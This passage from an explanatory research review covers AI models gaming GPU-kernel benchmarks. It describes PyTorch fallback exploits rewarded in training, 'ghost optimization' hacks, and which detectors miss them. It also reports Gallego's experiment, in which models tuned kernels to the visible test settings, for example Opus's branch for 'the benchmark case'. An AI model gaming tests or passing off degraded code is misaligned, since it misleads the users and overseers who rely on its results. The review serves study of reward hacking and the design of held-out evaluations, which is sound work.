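        ...                        # faulty CUDA kernel
    except Exception:
        return torch.nn.ReLU()(x)
```

If the kernel always fails, this program returns PyTorch's answer on every input. It meets the criterion on both readings, because its general path is correct and so is the program as a whole. Falling back to PyTorch would be a reasonable precaution in deployed software if the kernel usually worked. But the task was to write a kernel, and this program is rewarded without containing a working one.

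Training can strongly reinforce exploits such as calling PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues sampled 16 answers per task and scored each by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the average. If one answer earns a reward by calling PyTorch and the other 15 fail, it scores almost four. If half of the answers earned that same reward, each would score only one. An exploit therefore gets the biggest boost on tasks that the model can't yet solve without one.

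They responded by giving no reward to any program that contained `try`, `except`, `pass` or PyTorch's ready-made neural network functions, and by starting from a more capable model. These rules are easy to enforce, but they would also reject the repaired 64-channel kernel that sends larger sizes to PyTorch, which discourages models from adding fallbacks that make their kernels safe.

Later systems try to check whether the custom kernel does any of the computation. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of hack. In one, "ghost optimization", the program has a fast kernel and a call to PyTorch, but the condition that chooses between them always selects PyTorch. Other programs call PyTorch and then run a custom kernel that only copies the result or adds zero to it.

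The first check starts at the program's entry point and follows every reference from there to see whether any leads to a custom kernel. This catches a kernel that no other code refers to. It would miss ghost optimization, because the unused branch still refers to the kernel, so a second check, by an AI judge, has to catch those cases.

In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) record which kernels actually run. They found one program that skipped its kernel whenever the network was in training mode, which is the default, so they run each program in both training and normal mode. Recording which kernels run is better evidence than reading names in the source code, but a program can still pass by running a trivial kernel. Liu and colleagues describe a submission that used its own kernel for a simple sum and left the heavy computation to PyTorch. They call this lazy optimization, and add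 a reward based on measurements of where the program spends its time.

Yang and colleagues are more flexible. In their benchmark, models are asked to write kernels in a particular programming language, but a solution that falls back to PyTorch can still count as correct. The benchmark separately reports how many solutions actually use the language, so readers can see both whether a program works and whether the model wrote the part it was asked to write.

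### Repairs that retreat to slow code

Models asked to fix a fast path can also replace it with simpler code that is correct but much slower. In *CUDA Beaver*, Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) collected 213 broken GPU programs and gave models up to five attempts to repair each one. Some of the repairs did this, and the researchers call it "repair by degeneration".

A test of correctness alone can't detect it, so they also required each repair to reach a set fraction of a reference program's speed. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

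| Required speed, relative to the reference | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| None | 55.5% |
| 0.1 | 37.5% |
| 0.7 | 30.0% |
| 1.0 | 24.5% |
| 1.5 | 15.5% |

Nearly half of the total drop comes from the first step. About a third of the repairs that passed the correctness tests ran at less than a tenth of the reference speed. The other six models lost much less at that step, at most two percentage points.

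The broken program might also have been slow, so a slow repair doesn't prove that the model discarded a good design. Li and colleagues therefore also compared repairs that worked on the first attempt with those that took several. Across the models, about a third of the later successes were slower than the reference, and the share ranged from 9% to 56% for individual models.

These repairs contain only a correct general path, so they would pass any rule that requires nothing more. They don't give a working fast kernel to a user who asked for one, but they may be what another user needs. Someone whose program crashes in production might gladly accept a slow version for a week, as long as the model's response states that it removed the optimization.

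## An experiment on kernels selected by their benchmark score

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had AI models improve kernels step by step to get a higher benchmark score, then measured the final kernels' correctness and speed on a case that had not counted toward the score.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on 22 tasks for the graphics processor in Apple's M1 Pro chip. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) had already used the ten tasks from scientific computing, and the 12 from cryptography were new.

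### How the search chose a kernel

Each task had three visible settings and one hidden setting. A setting is a combination of parameters, such as an array size or the prime number used in modular arithmetic. The task descriptions required kernels to read these parameters at run time and to work for other values too.

Each search started from a working kernel and usually repeated these steps 10 to 15 times:

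1. The model saw the best kernel so far and the results of its last attempt, and wrote a new version.
2. The system ran the new version at the three visible settings.
3. If any output was wrong, the score was 0. Otherwise, the score was the geometric mean of the three speeds, each as a share of the hardware's limit.
4. The new version replaced the best one only if it scored higher.

At the end, Gallego measured the final kernel at the hidden setting. The prompts explained the scoring formula and reported the speed at each visible setting, but they did not ask the models to exploit the benchmark.

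A search counted as a win if the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel at the visible settings. The 65 completed searches produced 53 wins. In 16 of these wins (30%), the final kernel was either wrong or less than 5% faster than the starting kernel at the hidden setting.

### Why 16 wins did not carry over

An AI auditor used fixed rules to examine the code and records of each failed win, and Gallego reviewed its grades. The speeds below are relative to the starting kernel.

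| Finding | Wins | Visible settings | Hidden setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned the code that the visible settings ran and neglected the rest | 9 | 1.09 to 8.14 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Wrong code that no visible setting ran | 2 | 10.6 and 36.5 | Wrong output |
| Method fitted to the statistics of the visible settings | 3 | 1.13 to 6.87 | 0.94 to 1.02 |
| No room to improve at the hidden setting | 2 | 1.26 and 1.40 | 1.00 and 1.01 |

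All nine kernels in the first row passed the correctness test at the hidden setting, but eight were slower than the starting kernel. Unlike the ReLU kernel that returned its input, all nine satisfy the criterion on both the presence reading and the whole-program reading, as far as the tests show.

### A fast path for degree 2

The sumcheck task is one step in a method for proving that a computation is correct. The program receives d tables of numbers and takes a pair of values from each. It treats each pair as the values of a straight line at 0 and 1, then multiplies the lines' values together at each of the points 0, 1, …, d.

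Suppose d is 2, one table supplies 3 and 5, and the other supplies 2 and 7. The lines reach 7 and 12 at the point 2, so the three products are:

```
at 0:  3 × 2  = 6
at 1:  5 × 7  = 35
at 2:  7 × 12 = 84
```

The real program does this modulo a prime and adds up the products over all the pairs. All three visible settings had d = 2. In its fourth attempt, Opus added a branch for that case, which it described as "the benchmark case":

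```
if d == 2:
    compute the three products directly
else:
    loop over d tables and d + 1 points
```

The final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the starting one at the visible settings. It ran at 0.90 times the starting speed at the hidden setting, where d = 3 and each group of values takes eight multiplications instead of three. A kernel could be faster at both, since GPT-5.5's was 10.1 times as fast at the visible settings and 4.28 times as fast at the hidden one.

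The task description forbade writing values such as d into the code as fixed constants. Opus's kernel complied literally with this rule, since it read d at run time and then checked whether d was 2.

The hidden setting also used a different prime, so the 0.90 figure doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from the branch on d. When Gallego repeated the search, Opus wrote a kernel with no such branch, but it had improved multiplication only for the visible prime. This kernel ran at 5.3 times the starting speed at the visible settings and 0.89 times at the hidden one, and further measurements showed that the gap came from the choice of prime. A rule against branches on d would therefore not have prevented the problem.

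### A Fourier transform with a slow fallback

GPT-5.5's program for a three-dimensional Fourier transform has a worse general path. The visible settings were cubes with 32, 64 and 128 numbers per side. GPT-5.5 wrote a fast routine for each of these lengths and used the textbook formula for all other lengths.

That formula combines all N inputs to produce each output, so a line of 256 numbers takes 256 multiplications per output. The usual fast method takes eight stages, because 256 is 2⁸. Gallego points out that the fallback does about 32 times as much arithmetic as a result.

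The kernel was 2.95 times as fast as the starting one at the visible sizes, by far the largest gain on this task. At the hidden size of 256, it ran at 0.23 times the starting speed, so it took more than four times as long. The slowdown is much less than 32-fold, probably because both versions spend a lot of their time moving data. The kernels from Opus and Gemini gained less at the visible sizes but were 1.12 and 1.20 times as fast as the starting one at 256.

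The starting kernel already had the fast method, so GPT-5.5 replaced a good fallback with a poor one. The score did not drop, because none of the visible sizes used the fallback. If the program had kept the original code for other sizes, it could have had most of the gain without the loss.

By the earlier formula, GPT-5.5's transform saves time overall only if the three tuned sizes make up more than about 84% of the work, measured by the starting kernel's running time. For Opus's sumcheck kernel, the threshold for the visible settings is about 11%. Someone who usually works with d = 2 and the visible prime might reasonably prefer Opus's kernel, even though both programs have the same kind of neglected general path.

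### Neglected code without a guard

A kernel can favor the visible settings over the hidden one without any branch that checks for the visible ones. One task was carry-less multiplication, a form of binary multiplication common in cryptography. Opus rewrote a shared subroutine to look up intermediate results in a 16-entry table.

At the visible settings, the compiler copies this subroutine into the kernel three times, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting kernel. The hidden setting uses larger numbers and needs 15 copies. Together, the copies need more registers than the processor has, so some data goes to slower memory. At that setting, the kernel ran 0.34 times as fast as the starting kernel, although its answers were still correct.

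Gallego classifies this as gaming by implicit recognition of the test settings. Overfitting seems a better description, because Opus improved code that every setting uses and never mentions the hidden setting in its recorded reasoning. A second AI auditor also disagreed with the original grade and classified the kernel as fitted to the statistics of the visible settings.

### Wrong answers, unusual data and hardware limits

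The two kernels with wrong output had faults that no visible setting could expose. One drew random samples in d dimensions. Opus wrote versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent all other values of d to the version for 32. At the hidden value of 24, that version processed 32 entries when only 24 held data, so the samples had the wrong distribution. Gemini and GPT-5.5 both included general code for other dimensions, and at 24 their kernels were more than 17 times as fast as the starting kernel.

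In the other case, Gemini wrote separate arithmetic for a second prime. The arithmetic needed the constant 9,162,596,893, but Gemini used one that was off by five. GPT-5.5 used the right constant on the same task, and its gain was 46-fold at the visible settings and still 27-fold at the hidden one.

The three kernels fitted to statistics had no branch for a particular setting. One of Gemini's kernels sorted points into buckets and relied on them spreading evenly, as they did in the visible data. In the hidden data, about 38% of the points went to a single bucket, so one thread handled them while others waited, and the speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02. An Opus kernel relied on a similar assumption, and its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which still counted as carrying over.

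The last two failures are weak evidence about the kernels. In one, a wave simulation, both the starting kernel and Opus's version reached 97% of the hardware's limit at the hidden size, so no kernel could have been 5% faster there.

### What a held-out speed test needs

The audit suggests that a hidden test should check correctness and measure speed against the starting kernel. The test also has to leave room for improvement. A missing speedup is weak evidence of overfitting if the starting kernel is already close to the hardware's limit, or if nobody's kernel is faster at the hidden setting.

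The hidden setting should also be hard to guess. In a simulation of magnetism, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for grids with sides of 256, 1,024 and 2,048, while the hidden grid had a side of 1,536. A hidden side of 512 would have been a worse choice, because it is a power of two and a model might write special code for it without being given that size.

Changing only the size would miss some of the failures above. Exposing them required a different distribution of data for the bucket task and a setting that used the shared subroutine more heavily for the carry-less multiplication task.

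### When listing the settings works

A program can also have separate code for many settings and be fast at all of them. One task was a hash function that can work on two, three or four numbers at a time. The visible settings all used three and the hidden one used four. Opus wrote code for all three cases and tuned each equally. Its speedup was 1.63 at the visible settings and 1.06 at the hidden one, just enough to count as carrying over. GPT-5.5 tuned only the code for three numbers, and its speedup fell from 1.25 to 0.92.

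A task involving long chains of hashes gives a clearer example. In one search, GPT-5.5 wrote and tuned special code for several output widths, including the hidden width of 32 bytes, which is standard in one signature scheme. The resulting kernel was about 21 times as fast as the starting kernel at both the visible and the hidden settings. Program 2 also has a branch for a particular input, but it has no comparable code for inputs outside the tests.

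### Removing the hidden setting from the prompt

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions mistakenly included the hidden setting. One, for a transform used in encryption, gave the prime as "3329 or 8380417". The visible settings used 3329 and the hidden one used 8380417. GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each prime.

Four wins in the main experiment included code written for a hidden setting that the description had named. All four carried over and are among the 37 successes, but they show only that the model could prepare for a setting it had read about.

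Gallego then ran all three models again on these three tasks, once with the original descriptions and once with the hidden settings removed from them. With the original descriptions, four kernels had a branch written for the hidden setting. In all four cases, the same model wrote no such branch for the same task when the description left the setting out. The only such branch written without the hidden settings was GPT-5.5's code for 32-byte hashes, a width it could have known from published standards.

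The effect on speed is less clear. Seven of nine kernels passed the hidden test with the original descriptions, and eight of nine passed without the hidden settings. Gallego emphasizes GPT-5.5's result on the encryption task, where the speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68. The full results for that task make this hard to interpret:

| Model | Main experiment, setting named | Repeat, setting named | Repeat, setting removed |
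|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 2.21 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini | 3.96 | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.08 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

The other two models did better without the hidden setting in the prompt. Gemini's results also varied from 3.96 to 0.54 with the same description. GPT-5.5's drop could be chance, since each condition had only one run. The change in which branches the models wrote is better evidence, because it happened in all four cases.

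### How feedback can inflate a score

Suppose someone draws N test settings at random from all those a program might meet. The program's measured score is its average over these N, and its true score is its average over the whole population. If a program is chosen for its measured score, that score will tend to be higher than its true score.

Gallego proves a limit on this error that depends on how much the search learned from the tests. If the tests gave k yes-or-no answers, and scores can vary over a range B, then with probability at least 1 − β the true score is no more than r below the measured one:

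```
r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )
```

The reason is that k yes-or-no answers can lead a search to only about 2ᵏ programs. The formula allows for the chance that any of them looks good by luck.

For example, ten rounds with one answer each ("better" or "not better") give k = 10. With three test settings and 95% confidence, r is 1.33B, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed B. The small number of settings is a large part of the problem, because even for a single program chosen in advance, the same kind of bound would be 0.71B.

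Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1B would take about 530 settings with one-bit answers and about 67,000 with the detailed timings that the models received.

A second theorem shows that inflation of roughly this size can occur if programs can recognize test settings. It assumes that a program can sort settings into m equally common classes and that, for any choice of classes, some program scores σ above a base level on those classes and σ below it on the others.

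The search takes the classes in pairs and first tests whether a program that is better on class 1 and worse on class 2 beats the baseline. If it does, the test set contains at least as many settings from class 1 as from class 2. If a test set of 48 settings has five from class 1 and three from class 2, this program's measured score is 2σ/48 above the baseline's. Its true score equals the baseline's because the two classes are equally common in the population.

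After asking about every pair, the search combines the better choices into one program. It has used m/2 answers, and the true score still hasn't improved. On average, though, the measured score is higher by at least:

```
(σ/8) × √(m/N)
```

With 48 settings, 12 classes and the largest possible σ, six answers raise the measured score by at least 3 points out of 100 on average. The increase was about 14 points in Gallego's simulation. Gallego checked the proofs in Lean, assuming two standard inequalities.

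The second theorem requires at least four test settings per class, so it doesn't directly cover a benchmark with three fixed settings. But three fixed settings are easier to recognize, since a program can have a branch for each. The theorem shows that a search can inflate its score by recognizing test settings, and in the audit these models sometimes wrote the kind of code the theorem describes.

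Another result supports choosing hidden settings that are hard to guess. If a program can recognize only settings listed individually in its code, and each is very unlikely to come up, its score can be inflated only slightly. Hard-to-guess settings don't protect against code that favors a whole range of sizes or a typical distribution of data, as in the bucket task.

### How far the results can be trusted

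The study used one chip, and its main experiment gave each model one search per task. If the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. Gallego presents the study as evidence that these failures occur and of how they occur, not as a comparison of models.

Repeating three of Opus's searches gave mixed results. The sumcheck problem recurred in a different form, and a kernel for hash chains again carried over in full. On carry-less multiplication, Opus found no improvement, so the slowdown to 0.34 could not recur.

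Some of the smaller slowdowns may be measurement noise. On a heat-flow task in *Metal-Sci*, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 improved on the starting kernel, so their final kernels were identical to it. Gallego still measured them at 0.86 and 0.82 times its speed at the hidden size. Noise of this size could explain four of the 16 failures, which come from two other scientific tasks and lie between 0.88 and 1.01, but it could not explain the Fourier transform's 0.23. Timings on the cryptographic tasks were generally steadier, and varied by less than 1% on three of the four tasks that Gallego checked.

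The grades also involve judgment. The second AI auditor agreed with the first on the grade in 15 of 21 cases, and on whether the kernel exploited the benchmark in 18 of 21. The first auditor and one of the models it judged were both Claude models, but the auditor had to cite specific code and measurements for every grade.

### SPEC's rule for compiler optimizations

Compiler makers have also tuned their products to known benchmarks. The non-profit Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes benchmarks that computer makers use to compare processors and servers. Its CPU benchmarks are real programs whose source code compiler makers can read.

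SPEC (2020) lists correctness and speed as separate requirements in its rules for the CPU 2017 benchmarks. An optimization must generate correct code for more programs than those in the benchmark, and it must "improve performance for a class of programs larger than" the benchmark. SPEC concedes that the line between legitimate and benchmark-specific optimizations is sometimes hard to draw.

SPEC enforced the speed requirement against an Intel compiler in early 2024. It marked the results with a notice, including SPEC (2022), a result for a Dell server. The notice says the compiler sped up one program, which converts XML documents to other formats, "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". It describes the optimization as having "narrow applicability" and doesn't mention wrong output. SPEC kept the old results for reference but said it would publish no more that used the optimization.

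Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports more than 2,600 marked results. It also cites an estimate that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by 9%. That score is a geometric mean over ten programs, so if only the XML program benefited, it would have to run about 2.4 times as fast to produce that gain.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two servers with similar Intel processors. The newer one was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on the XML program. Its newer compiler no longer had the special optimization for that program. The servers came from different manufacturers, so this isn't a controlled test, but the pattern fits SPEC's explanation.

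The rules for SPEC's CPU 2026 benchmarks are more specific. They ban "benchmark specials", which SPEC defines as methods tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that they don't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. The first two tests are meant to be objective:

- A method is a special if it recognizes a benchmark by something like its name, includes part of the benchmark's code, input or output, or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark.
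- A method is not a special if it speeds up at least one independent piece of real-world code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on and ten with it off.

If a method meets both tests or neither, reviewers use less formal criteria. One is whether its preconditions are too specific to apply to real programs. Another is whether any "magic numbers" it uses are also nearly optimal for at least one real program.

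In the sorting examples, Program 1 would fare better under these rules because a cutoff near 16 works well in many real sorting libraries. Program 2 contains a test's input and output, so it would count as a special case unless it also helped independent code.

GPT-5.5's Fourier transform would probably pass SPEC's second test if a real program needed many transforms of length 128. But a method only has to help somewhere to pass, and this transform also became much slower at other lengths. Detecting that slowdown requires also timing the transform at lengths the fast routines don't cover.
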